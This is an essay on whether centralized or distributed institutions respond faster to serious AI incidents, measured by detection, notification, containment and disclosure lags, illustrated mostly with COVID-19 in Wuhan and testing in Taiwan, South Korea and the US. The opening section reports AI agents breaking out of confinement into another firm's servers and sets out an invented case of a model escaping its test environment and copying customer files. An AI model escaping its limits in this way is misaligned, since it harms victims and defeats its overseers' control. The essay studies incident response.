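# Centralized and distributed institutions in responding to a serious AI incident

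## What centralized and distributed mean, and how to time a response

When an artificial intelligence (AI) model does something dangerous, people have to notice it, warn those at risk, stop it and change whatever let it happen. How well they do this depends partly on who has the right to investigate, warn others and act.

Suppose a company is testing a new model on a closed set of computers. The model finds a flaw in the software that confines it, reaches the internet and logs in to another firm's servers. An engineer may see this in the logs, or the other firm may notice first. Someone must then decide whether to tell the victim, the government and the public, and someone must have the power to shut the model down even if a product launch suffers. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI had warnings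 before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had missed warning signs weeks earlier. Would such an event be handled better by one authority in charge of AI development or by several independent bodies?

A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI model causes major harm, comes close to causing it, or escapes the limits its operator set. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, only for events that cause actual harm: a death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Under its definitions, an event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not is a hazard. A model that escaped its test environment and broke nothing would therefore be a hazard. The people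 responsible would still have to find, report and stop it, and in the first hours they could not know whether it was a hazard or an incident.

### Three senses of centralization

In the 1830s the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville complained in *Democracy in America* that centralization had become "a word of general and daily use, without any precise meaning". He separated central government, where one power makes the general laws and conducts foreign relations, from central administration, where one power also runs local affairs. The two tend to go together, but France under Louis XIV had as central a government as Tocqueville could imagine and a much less centralized administration than France had in Tocqueville's own time. In a New England township he counted nineteen officials, most of whom did not answer to one another.

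Anyone comparing responses to AI incidents needs a similar distinction, plus a term for the companies. *Political centralization* means that few people or bodies can lawfully challenge, expose or replace those who rule. *Administrative centralization* means that one agency has the authority to decide and act on a given task, under any kind of regime. *Developer concentration* means that few organisations build the most capable AI models. In the extreme case, a single project builds them.

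A country can score high on one of these and low on another. Taiwan, a democracy, set up a National Health Command Center after the 2003 SARS outbreak to pool data and plan for the next epidemic. In autocratic Russia, Vladimir Putin left regional governors to manage COVID-19. *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats* (Stasavage, 2020) describes both cases. A democracy can go further than Taiwan did and give one agency sole authority over a decision, such as which tests for a disease laboratories may use. Several AI developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, compete in China, even though it is a one-party state. A democracy could in principle merge its developers into one government project.

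In a distributed arrangement, several independent bodies can each detect, disclose or act on a problem without the others' permission. Even ten competing companies have a centralized system of disclosure if they all need a ministry's permission to publish a warning. A country can also distribute one task and centralize another, for example by letting anyone raise an alarm but only one office order a shutdown.

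### Four lags and a correction

An invented incident shows how to time a response. On 2 March, a model under test escapes its environment and starts copying customer files from a hosting company. On 9 March, an engineer at the developer reads the logs and understands what has happened. The developer warns the hosting company on 12 March. On 13 March, the hosting company cancels the stolen passwords, which ends the copying. The developer informs the national regulator on 16 March and the public on 30 March.

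| Interval | Starts | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | The incident begins, 2 March | Someone who could act recognises it, 9 March | 7 days |
| Notification lag | Recognition, 9 March | The developer tells those affected, 12 March, and the authorities, 16 March | 3 days and 7 days |
| Containment lag | Recognition, 9 March | The harmful activity ends, 13 March | 4 days |
| Disclosure lag | Recognition, 9 March | The developer tells the public, 30 March | 21 days |

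Notification, containment and disclosure times all start at recognition, so they overlap and can't be meaningfully added together. Detection and containment times don't overlap, and they add up to the eleven days for which the model had access to the files. An instant shutdown on 9 March would have shortened that access by four days. Recognizing the incident on 3 March, and still taking four days to contain the model, would have shortened it by six.

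*Course correction* means replacing a policy or practice once evidence shows it is failing. If the developer keeps using the flawed test environment until 20 April, course correction has taken 42 days from recognition. A company could be quick on all four lags and still do badly at course correction if it kept ending break-outs without fixing their cause.

Public health officials already time their responses this way. Their 7-1-7 target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the health authorities, and seven more to complete early actions such as sending investigators and confirming the cause in a laboratory. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) describes work with officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda to apply the target to 41 outbreaks and other health threats. The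 median times were six days for detection, less than a day for notification and eight days for the early actions. Only 11 of the 41 events met all three limits, and the slowest detection took 157 days.

Detection in these outbreaks depended mostly on people far from the capital, while help from the national level often sped up the response. Of the 41 obstacles to detection, officials traced 25 to clinics and local communities, often because health workers had not suspected the disease. Obstacles to notification arose most often in the districts and provinces in between. The national level accounted for 29 of the 65 factors that sped up a response, more than any other level. These figures are rough because each country picked the events it reviewed, and the officials who had handled the outbreaks also judged what had gone wrong.

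Applying the method to AI requires one change, which is to date detection from when a person who could act recognizes the event. Bochner and colleagues date it from when any source or system first records the event, but computers log a great deal that nobody reads. If the logs in the invented case recorded the break-out on 2 March, the detection lag under that rule would be zero, even if nobody had read them. Dating detection from recognition avoids this, though it leaves room for argument about who understood what, and when.

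Records are also incomplete. In *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, which covers Thailand from January 2024 to June 2025, only 827 of 1,435 events had all the dates needed for a full assessment, and 410 of those met every target. Incidents that operators conceal permanently are a worse problem, because they have no recorded lag and so make secretive institutions look better than they are.

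### The argument for a single authority

The case for a single authority starts with the harm caused by delay, which grows for as long as the dangerous activity continues. Stopping the activity usually hurts somebody, by withdrawing a product or cutting off paying customers, and those people will resist. Each institution that can veto the decision gives them another chance to block it. A single authority gives them the fewest chances, so it should reach a decision soonest.

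The political scientist Stasavage finds this pattern over a thousand years. When drought ruined the rice crop in the Yangtze Valley in 1012, the Chinese emperor Zhenzong obtained thirty thousand bushels of a drought-resistant variety and sent it to the stricken areas with officials to teach farmers how to grow it. When England faced famine in 1315, barons and localities set their own policies, and Edward II lacked the officials to enforce his limits on prices and exports. The Dutch Republic let provinces and towns refuse to pay for common efforts. It lost to the English in the summer of 1653 for lack of a fleet, and did not approve money for one until January 1654.

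The Dutch trouble came more from the rule that joined the bodies than from their number. Suppose three bodies each have an 80% chance, on a given day, of seeing that a dangerous model must be stopped, and that they judge independently. If all three must agree, the chance of a stop that day is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. If any one of them can order it alone, the chance is 1 − (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or just over 99%. In a strictly distributed arrangement, any one body can act alone, so the argument from speed has little force against it. Its weakness is false alarms. If each body has a 5% chance of ordering a needless stop, at least one of the three will do so about 14% of the time. Bodies that all rely on the same company's reports are also unlikely to judge independently, so adding more of them helps less than the arithmetic suggests.

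The argument also assumes that the authority knows about the danger and wants to end it. In 862, during a famine in Huainan and Henan, Emperor Yizong kept requisitioning food from those provinces to supply his southern armies.

### The argument for independent bodies

People low in a hierarchy, such as a doctor on a ward or an engineer reading logs, are often the first to see a danger. Their superiors control their careers and may be blamed for the problem, so subordinates have a reason to soften or withhold the news. A journalist, a rival or a court might still make it public, but not if the rulers also control the press and the courts. The rulers then persist with a failing policy, because they don't know it is failing or because nobody can hold them accountable. A single authority of this sort is therefore likely to recognise and correct problems later than distributed institutions would.

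The argument depends on information suppression, in which someone deliberately withholds or alters information about a danger or punishes people for releasing it. Stasavage blames such suppression for the early spread of COVID-19 in Wuhan, China.

Its best-known source is the economist Amartya Sen's work on famine. Sen (1999) wrote in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent and democratic country with a relatively free press. India's last famine came in 1943, four years before independence. China, which was in many ways doing better economically than India, lost nearly 30 million people to famine between 1958 and 1961, while the policies responsible stayed in place for three years. Sen attributed this to China having no opposition parties in parliament, no free press and no multiparty elections. He argued that democracy also protects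 against economic and social disasters in general.

The leaders' ignorance explains only part of the Chinese case. As Stasavage notes, senior party members argued heatedly over the famine, and Peng Dehuai, Mao Zedong's principal critic at a party conference in 1959, lost all his posts. The leadership had the information, but no one could force it to change course. Better reporting to a single authority would therefore address only half of Sen's argument.

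Critics dispute the rule about famine. Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid*, cite arguments that people have died of famine under some democratic governments, and that Sen's theory cannot explain when autocracies prevent such deaths. These arguments weaken the claim that the rule has no exceptions, but not the claim that criticism and elections push governments to act. Sen called famine "in many ways, the easiest case to analyze". Governments know how to prevent a famine, and reporters can see its victims. An AI model copying files inside a data centre has no visible victims, so a free press may learn nothing unless an insider, a victim or an inspector can speak.

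When India locked down against COVID-19, Sen argued in *Listening as governance* that fighting a pandemic is not like fighting a war. He accepted that a war goes best when a leader can give orders without consultation, but said that a government that does not listen during a pandemic will miss, for example, that a sudden lockdown leaves migrant labourers with no income and no way home. An AI incident requires both orders and listening. People have to obey an order to cut off a runaway model at once, but responders also have to listen to many people to find out why it escaped and whom it harmed.

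The two arguments are therefore compatible. The argument from speed predicts that a single authority will have a short containment lag, and the argument from learning predicts that it will have long detection, notification and disclosure lags and will correct course late. Which pattern matters more depends on how fast the harm grows and how visible it is from outside.

### The older debate about AI, and the evidence from COVID-19

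A related paper from before the pandemic, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), asks how far the world should place AI policy under a single global institution. In favour of centralising, it cites the authority of the World Trade Organization and the savings to states from not having to staff and attend dozens of overlapping bodies. Separate bodies can also work against each other. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and took decades to resolve the conflict with climate policy.

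Cihon and colleagues argued that one disadvantage of a central body is the time it takes to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Once set up, a central body may fail to adapt, and lobbyists need to target only one institution. A distributed system would fail as completely only if all its parts failed at once. They concluded that the outcome depends on the design, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They were writing about rule-making over years, but an AI incident may be over in days. The delay in setting up an institution therefore matters even more, and whatever coordinates the response has to exist beforehand.

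Serious AI incidents are still few, recent and unlike one another, so it is hard to compare institutions from those incidents alone. COVID-19 allows a better comparison because nearly every government faced the same threat at nearly the same time. Differences in how they fared therefore owe less to the threat itself and more to what each government did. Earlier epidemics still complicate the comparison. Taiwan and South Korea, two of the early successes, had rebuilt their defences after SARS and MERS, coronavirus outbreaks that barely touched most Western countries. Their results may reflect that experience rather than their form of government.

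## Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

Local leaders had been slow to pass on bad news during the SARS epidemic, so in 2004 China started a national direct reporting system. A hospital could enter a patient's details into a computer and alert Beijing within hours. The government spent 700 million yuan on the network and connected 98% of medical agencies above the county level, according to *How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases*. A doctor who could not identify a disease could still log it as "pneumonia of unknown etiology" (unknown cause).

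The system had a good record. In July 2019, more than 8,200 officials practised tracing a feverish traveller, according to a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted in 2020. That November, the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), the national public health agency, warned the public about pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases. But nobody in Wuhan entered the new pneumonia into the system until 3 January 2020, a week after doctors had begun to raise the alarm.

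### The first reports and the leak

The political scientist Dali Yang reconstructed the outbreak in the 2024 book *Wuhan*. Oxford University Press' *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (2024) gives the main dates. The first patient in the official record developed symptoms on 8 December 2019, though officials identified that case only in retrospect. On 24 December, Wuhan Central Hospital sent lung fluid from a 65-year-old deliveryman at the city's Huanan Seafood Market to Vision Medicals, a private laboratory in Guangzhou. Three days later, instead of sending results as usual, the company phoned the doctors to say it had found a new coronavirus, according to the Chinese magazine Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020).

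On 27 December, clinicians at several hospitals reported unexplained pneumonia to local disease control centres. On 29 December, a doctor, Zhang Jixian, and her hospital reported seven cases to the city and provincial governments' health commissions. The first three patients came from one family with no known connection to the market, which suggested that the disease might spread between people.

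On 30 December the city commission sent hospitals two urgent notices, asking them to report similar cases and demanding secrecy. Someone leaked the notices online that day. Yang recounted in Good Authority's *China’s early warning system didn’t work on covid-19. Here’s the story* (2020) that Gao Fu, the director of China CDC, came across them in group chats that evening. Gao phoned the head of Wuhan's disease control centre, learned that the city had far more cases than the threshold for reporting, and alerted the National Health Commission, the country's top health authority. A national team was in Wuhan the next day. Officials in Taiwan also noticed the leak and wrote to the World Health Organization (WHO) about it.

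On the afternoon of 31 December, with national approval, Wuhan announced 27 cases of viral pneumonia but did not mention a coronavirus. China CDC later counted 104 cases and 15 deaths for December.

### Why the reporting system failed

The network let doctors report directly to Beijing, but hospitals also answered to local Communist Party bureaucracies. Over the years, hospitals had come to let local health authorities decide whether to report a troublesome infection. On 3 January, an official from a district disease control centre told Wuhan Central Hospital that it should report "only after superiors had notified us", according to a leaked hospital document described by the New York Times. City and provincial health authorities had to confirm a case before it went further. On 9 January, staff at another hospital, Zhongnan, entered two cases in the network anyway. The computer showed that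 it had accepted the cases, but they then disappeared.

The disease control centres could not bypass local governments, because every province, city and district has its own centre, which reports to the health commission of its own government. In *Dali Yang* (Peaple, 2024), an interview about his book, Yang called the arrangement "fragmented authoritarianism", in which political power is concentrated at the top while local governments are responsible for much of health policy.

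Those governments had a lot to lose. Cheng noted in *Wuhan* (2026), a review of Yang's book, that superiors marked officials down for bad events on their watch. Wuhan had just hosted the World Military Games and was eager to boost its economy. The city and the province were about to hold their annual political meetings, when officials want newspapers to report achievements. Hospitals did not want people to know that their doctors might be infected. Yang thinks nobody had to give an explicit order to keep quiet, because everyone could work out what was expected.

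China therefore combined high political centralization with a divided administration. Hospitals, laboratories and several layers of government all knew about the disease, but the arrangement was not distributed, because almost all of them needed permission to disclose it. More administrative centralization might have helped. If hospitals had answered to China CDC for their disease reports, Wuhan's leaders would have had less chance to hold those reports back.

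### What local officials hid

Without waiting for permission, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, privately shared a patient's test result on 30 December to warn friends and colleagues to protect themselves. Several other doctors did the same. The result was slightly wrong because a Beijing laboratory had identified the virus as SARS rather than a close relative. Caixin found that this mistake set off the first public alarm, because the word SARS frightened people in a way that "unexplained pneumonia" did not. A rule against spreading unverified information would have stopped the warning, even though it was accurate enough for a doctor deciding whether to wear a mask.

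The city's health commission and Li's hospital reprimanded him the next morning. On 1 January the police announced that they had punished eight people for spreading rumours about the outbreak, and national television broadcast the news the next day. On 3 January Li signed a police letter acknowledging that sharing the information was "illegal" (China Media Project, 2020). He fell ill a week later and died of COVID-19 on 7 February. Yang told the Associated Press (AP) that the punishments amounted to "intimidation of an entire profession".

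*China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020) is an AP report that draws on internal China CDC bulletins and other documents the AP obtained. China CDC registered no new cases between 5 and 17 January, while hundreds of patients were arriving at hospitals in Wuhan and across the country. The AP could not establish whether local officials had failed to report these cases or national officials had failed to record them.

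There is firmer evidence that Wuhan officials kept the count low. From 3 January the city's health commission counted patients only if they had been to the market or in close contact with a patient who had, according to a leaked copy of its diagnostic guide. On 11 January the commission announced 41 confirmed cases, with no new patients since 3 January and no infections among medical staff. A later China CDC study showed that more than half a dozen doctors and nurses had fallen ill by the time a national expert team finished its visit that month. Zeng Guang, an epidemiologist who came from Beijing on 9 January, recalled local officials saying the illness was much like seasonal flu and that none of several hundred close contacts had caught it.

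The market rule was partly an honest mistake. Most of the first patients did have links to the market, and SARS had come from animals. Some leading experts also feared that a broader definition would give them too many people to test in the middle of the flu season, Yang told Peaple. But the rule excluded the cases that could refute the theory behind it, because sick people with no link to the market were the best evidence that the virus passed between humans. On 3 January, Zhongnan Hospital identified a sick family of three with no link to the market, but their cases did not change the official view.

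### What the national authorities held back

Local concealment cannot explain everything. The team of experts from Beijing that reached Wuhan on 31 December soon heard that laboratories had found a new virus, according to a New York Times article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. On 1 January an official at the provincial health commission phoned a genomics company and told it to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy those it had. On 3 January the National Health Commission issued its own order, which Caixin saw. The order barred institutions from publishing anything about the disease and required laboratories to hand their samples to approved facilities or destroy them.

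The order delayed the release of the virus's genetic sequence, which scientists elsewhere needed to identify the virus and design tests. *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), an AP investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, found that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded the virus by 2 January and two other government laboratories had by 5 January. Scientists in Bangkok, meanwhile, found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. A team in Shanghai under Zhang Yongzhen had also decoded the virus by 5 January and warned the National Health Commission that it was probably infectious. Zhang's team published its sequence on 11 January without waiting for the authorities, and the government laboratories released theirs a day later. The AP blamed the delay on both official secrecy and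 rivalry among Chinese health institutions.

As early as 6 January, health officials in Beijing had also closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus, according to an AP investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The same day, China CDC raised its internal emergency level to the second highest, but it had no authority to warn the public. Xi Jinping, China's leader, gave instructions about the outbreak at a meeting of the party's top committee on 7 January. The government has never published those instructions.

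Thailand confirmed its first case on 13 January, which was what alarmed China's leadership, according to the AP. The next day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. Ma called the outbreak "the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003", according to a memo of the meeting, and told every locality to prepare for a pandemic. On 15 January the commission sent the provinces 63 pages of instructions marked "not to be publicly disclosed", and China CDC moved to its highest emergency level. That day Li Qun, who ran the agency's emergency centre and had just been put in charge of planning for the emergency, told state television that the risk of sustained spread between people was low.

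The AP got these documents from an anonymous source and confirmed their contents with two other people in public health. In February, the authorities published a notice that left out key details of the teleconference.

In response to the secret orders, hospitals opened fever clinics, and the authorities sent out approved test kits and relaxed the criteria for confirming a case. Wuhan recorded four new cases on 17 January, 17 the next day and 136 the day after that. But residents did not know to avoid crowds, and the city held a banquet for tens of thousands of people. The AP estimated that more than 3,000 people caught the virus during this week of public silence.

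By 19 January, local and national officials were preparing to blame each other. That day the local authorities said they had done well under the National Health Commission's leadership. The commission replied that it had also done well, but that the local authorities were mainly responsible. A new group of experts had just finished assessing the city. It included Zhong Nanshan, known for his work on SARS, and Yuen Kwok-yung of the University of Hong Kong. On 20 January Zhong told television viewers that the virus spread between people and had infected 14 medical staff. Xi made his first public comments on the outbreak the same day.

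### The lockdown

Once the leadership decided to act openly, it moved fast. Xi approved the closure of Wuhan and the rest of Hubei province on the afternoon of 22 January. The city announced its lockdown at about 2:30 the next morning and closed the exits at 10 a.m. About 500,000 people left in between. By then China had reported 830 cases and 25 deaths, according to *COVID-19* (2021), the report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a group the WHO's member states had requested.

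The government then sent 344 medical teams with more than 44,000 health workers to Hubei. On 5 February it opened two temporary hospitals in Wuhan with 2,400 beds between them. The average time from first symptoms to laboratory confirmation fell from 12 days early in the outbreak to three days in early February. A joint WHO-China mission that month credited the lockdown and other measures with rapidly reducing transmission, though the Independent Panel acknowledged that they caused severe hardship. Swaine (2020), who studied China's crisis management, judged that the central authorities generally followed established procedures to good effect, with early reporting the major exception.

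The scale of the response supports the argument that a single authority can act quickly. The response did less to contain the virus early, because much of the holiday travel out of Wuhan had already happened. All of China's provinces had detected the virus by 29 January.

### What earlier action would have prevented

*Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much the delay mattered. The researchers, one of whom worked at Wuhan's disease control centre, simulated the outbreak in 340 cities, starting with five infected people in Wuhan on 1 December. They used smartphone location data to estimate how much people travelled and met.

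The simulation moves people through four groups: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and removed. In a city of N people, of whom S are susceptible and I infectious, the expected number of new infections per day is c × I × S/N, where c is the number of contacts per day through which one infectious person would pass on the virus. Lai and colleagues assumed that without controls each patient infects 2.2 others over 5.8 days, which makes c about 0.38. Exposed people become infectious after 5.2 days on average. Infectious people move to the removed group when they recover or when doctors find and isolate them.

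China's controls affected different parts of this process. Keeping people at home lowered c, and faster diagnosis shortened the time patients could infect others. Travel bans reduced the number of infectious people moving between cities. Lai and colleagues then shifted the controls to earlier dates and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

| Start of controls | Reduction in cases | Middle half of simulations | Cities affected |
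|---|---|---|---|
| Actual timing | – | – | 308 |
| One week earlier | 66% | 50% to 82% | 192 |
| Two weeks earlier | 86% | 81% to 90% | 130 |
| Three weeks earlier | 95% | 93% to 97% | 61 |

Starting a week later would have tripled the number of cases, and starting three weeks later would have multiplied it by 18. These figures are consistent with an outbreak that doubles about every five days. At that rate, cases double almost three times in two weeks, so acting two weeks earlier would leave about a seventh of the cases.

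The estimates are uncertain. Lai and colleagues based their figures for how the virus spreads on patients with symptoms, so they probably missed many mild infections. They also could not rule out that the weather contributed to the decline. Johns Hopkins' review, *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, adds that the simulation treats isolation as perfect, which probably exaggerates the benefit of finding cases.

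The simulation also makes a political assumption, which matters more for comparing institutions. It applies the whole package of controls earlier, as if a government could have closed cities on 2 January, when Wuhan had disclosed only 27 cases. Probably no government would have done this, so the 95% figure is best treated as an upper limit. The 66% figure is more realistic because it assumes a start one week earlier, on about 16 January, when the leadership had already told the provinces to prepare for a pandemic.

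An earlier response could have begun with measures short of a lockdown. Lai and colleagues estimated that China would have had five times as many cases without improved detection and isolation, and 2.6 times as many without the reductions in contact. In the first days of January, Wuhan's officials could have started looking for patients with no link to the market. Yang argues that people who remembered SARS would also have put on masks if anyone had told them the virus resembled it.

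### China's defence of its timing

The Chinese government denies suppressing information and says it immediately told the WHO. In June 2020 it published a white paper with its own chronology, which *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength* summarises. According to the white paper, a hospital reported the first cases on 27 December, Wuhan informed the public on 31 December and advised people to wear masks, and the National Health Commission shared the genome with the WHO on 12 January.

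The dates are broadly accurate, but they leave out what prompted the disclosures. Wuhan published its bulletin a day after the leak. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found that the WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from Taiwan's email, a translated news story about a leaked notice, and its own China office, which had read Wuhan's bulletin. None of these was a direct notification from Beijing. Chinese officials briefed the WHO on 3 January, after it had asked for information. The government laboratories released the genome ten days after the Wuhan Institute of Virology decoded it, and only after Zhang Yongzhen had released it.

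Officials also said the order to laboratories was meant to prevent an accidental release of the virus and to get consistent results from four state laboratories. Safety is a good reason to move samples to secure facilities, but not to withhold the virus's sequence, which cannot infect anyone. The need for consistent results could justify a delay of a few days, but it does not explain why the authorities forbade scientists to warn of the danger.

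A better defence is that the evidence was uncertain and a false alarm would have damaged the authorities' credibility. This could excuse their silence before 14 January, but it is a much weaker defence for the days afterwards, when officials publicly called the risk of sustained spread low and gave the WHO the same assurance. The Independent Panel agrees that there was no definitive proof of spread between people in December, though there were signs that it was likely. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist at the University of Hong Kong, told the AP that if officials "cry wolf", people may not listen the next time. Ray Yip, who once headed the American CDC's office in China, considered waiting until 20 January "not an unreasonable delay", given how much officials were already doing in private.

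China's defenders also rightly point out that many other governments wasted more time after 20 January, with far better information. The Wuhan record alone therefore cannot show that democracies respond better, though it can show where delays occurred in one politically centralized country.

### The four lags in Wuhan

The length of the lags depends on whose recognition they are measured from. Local disease control centres could have acted on the reports they received on 27 December. The national leadership had recognised a likely pandemic by 14 January, if not before.

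| Interval | From local recognition, 27 December | From national recognition, 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lag, from 8 December | 19 days | 37 days |
| Notification lag | 3 days to China CDC, through a leak; 7 days to the first WHO briefing | Same day to the provinces |
| Disclosure lag | 4 days for the outbreak; 24 days for spread between people | 6 days for spread between people |
| Containment lag, to the lockdown | 27 days | 9 days |

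The detection lag is a minimum estimate, because the first recorded patient was probably not the first person infected. The containment figures are also too short if containment means ending the spread. Lai and colleagues estimated that new cases outside Hubei fell below ten a day only in early March, more than nine weeks after the first reports, and they expected Hubei to take another four weeks. China later kept strict controls until late 2022.

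Of the 27 days between local recognition and the lockdown, 18 passed before the national leadership told the provinces to prepare for a pandemic. Xi approved the closure eight days later, and carrying it out took less than a day. So the delay came mostly from how officials handled information: local officials under-reported cases, and national officials restricted what scientists could publish. The people who got information out were mostly outside the chain of command or acting without its permission. They included whoever leaked the notices, Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai, and the scientists in Bangkok whose patient finally alarmed Beijing.

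## Testing for the virus in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States

By mid-March 2020, South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people for the virus and the United States only 71,000, The Week reported, though the United States has more than six times as many people. When the virus reached them in January, both countries and Taiwan had elected governments, a free press, and hospitals and laboratories outside the government's direct control, so these were not enough for a fast response.

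### Taiwan's early warning

At about 2 a.m. on 31 December 2019, a user of PTT, Taiwan's largest online bulletin board, posted a screenshot of Li Wenliang's messages from Wuhan. An hour later a doctor at Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control (Taiwan CDC) shared the post in a private chat group, where Lo Yi-chun, the agency's deputy head, noticed it. The mention of SARS alarmed Lo. The post also included a laboratory report with no date or official stamp, which suggested to Lo that a doctor had passed it on straight after getting the result, according to the Taipei Times (2020).

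Lo forwarded the post to other officials and experts, and within hours the agency had emailed the WHO, according to CNA's *How an online post forewarned Taiwan about COVID-19* (2020). It also asked China CDC for details. The WHO replied only that it had passed the message to its experts, and China sent a press release, according to Taiwan CDC's *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (2020). That day, without waiting for confirmation, Taiwanese officials began checking passengers from Wuhan before they left the plane, because they assumed the disease spread between people.

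The inspections found few possible cases. By 16 January, officials had checked 2,845 passengers and crew on 26 flights and found 13 with symptoms, according to Taiwan CDC's *Two experts from Taiwan visit Wuhan to understand and obtain information* (2020). Nine people had met the criteria for a suspected case, and all tested negative. Taiwan confirmed its first case on 21 January.

The early alarm was more useful for the preparations it started. Taiwan CDC's laboratory began making its own test kits in January, according to *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan*. Two experts also went to Wuhan. In April, during a dispute with the WHO over what Taiwan had told it, Taiwan CDC said it had concluded after the visit that the disease could spread between people. But in its January notice, the agency had said only that limited spread between people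 could not be ruled out.

On 20 January, Taiwan activated its Central Epidemic Command Center, which brought officials and medical experts together under one command. The centre took charge of epidemic control and could draw on resources from every ministry and from private organisations, according to *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19*. It decided which patients hospitals had to report, set procedures for testing and quarantine, checked whether public and private hospitals were ready, and held a press conference every day. From 7 February, Taiwan barred foreigners who had been in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau in the previous 14 days, and residents returning from the mainland had to quarantine at home for 14 days, according to *A pre-symptomatic incubation model for precision strategies of screening, quarantine, and isolation*.

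Taiwan therefore centralized its decisions but took information from anyone who had it, including an anonymous forum user. Lo could act on the post without first asking a local government to confirm it, which Chinese health officials would have had to do.

### South Korea's private test makers

South Korea handled its 2015 MERS outbreak badly. Tests were so scarce that sick people went from hospital to hospital looking for a diagnosis, and nearly half of those infected had been exposed in hospitals, according to ProPublica's *How South Korea Scaled Coronavirus Testing While the US Fell Dangerously Behind*. The government then changed the rules so that it could approve tests almost immediately in an emergency. The disease control agency, KCDC, can have the drug regulator exempt a test kit from the usual examination. The rule covers medical devices but not new drugs or vaccines, as *Biodefense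 and emergency use authorization* explains.

KCDC used this power early. On 27 January, when the country had four confirmed cases, officials called representatives of more than 20 medical companies to a meeting at a Seoul train station during Lunar New Year celebrations. They said the country needed a test immediately and promised swift approval, according to *How South Korea trounced US in race to test people for coronavirus* (2020), a Reuters investigation reprinted in Dawn. The government approved one company's kit on 4 February and another's on 12 February, and four kits were on the market by mid-March.

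This speed put accuracy at risk because the government approved the kits without trials on patients. KCDC reduced the risk by publishing its test methods and having more than 100 laboratories cross-check the results, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*. South Korea's arrangement was not strictly distributed, because one agency set the standard and companies still needed permission to sell a kit. But the agency used its authority to bring in more suppliers.

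By late March South Korea could test an average of 12,000 people a day and up to 20,000, and results usually came back in six to 24 hours, according to Caixin Global's *Why South Korea Is Winning Its Covid-19 Fight* (2020). By 28 March it had tested 369,530 people and found 9,645 cases, according to *Evaluation of Four Commercial Kits for SARS-CoV-2 Real-Time Reverse-Transcription Polymerase Chain Reaction*.

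### The faulty American kit

The United States approved its first test on 4 February, the same day as South Korea. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, authorised a kit from the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) one day after receiving the full application. Other suppliers soon followed in South Korea, but the United States had no other authorised test until 29 February.

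The CDC had given the job to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and no procedures for manufacturing kits. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS), describes what went wrong. The lead scientist asked for about 20 more staff and got about 13, some part-time. The team had no patient samples, so it needed artificial viral material to check that the kit worked. Outside manufacturers could not supply any for at least two weeks, so another CDC laboratory made both the viral material and the kit's ingredients, which it normally kept apart to avoid contamination. The CDC then shipped kits before it had finished checking their quality. Its scientists later concluded that contamination had caused false positive results and that a design flaw might have too.

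State and local public health laboratories noticed the fault within days. By 10 February, ten had reported that one component did not work, and two days later 26 had. But the FDA dealt with the CDC, as the kit's developer, and had little contact with the laboratories using it. It assumed that dozens were testing until media reports suggested otherwise. On 21 February it asked the CDC and learned that only seven were testing, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022).

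The approval rules and a shortage of virus samples gave the CDC a monopoly on testing in practice, although no law did. Other laboratories could apply for authorisation, but many did not know this. Applicants had to show that their tests worked, but few could get the samples of the virus they needed to do this. Of the 226 developers who told the inspector general that they had tried to get such material, 173 found it at least somewhat challenging.

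Capable laboratories therefore had to wait. The University of Washington's virology laboratory started work on its own test in early January and later became the state's largest provider of tests, able to run 8,500 a day, according to the university's *Racing against a pandemic*. In February, the CDC was running only a few dozen tests a day at its headquarters, according to NPR's *Why The Warning That Coronavirus Was On The Move In U.S. Cities* (2020).

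The CDC also decided who should be tested. For most of February, its guidelines covered people with symptoms who had been to Hubei or been in contact with a confirmed patient, and hospital patients who had recently been anywhere in China. Like Wuhan's rule about the seafood market, these criteria excluded the patients who could have shown that the virus was spreading locally.

### The Seattle Flu Study

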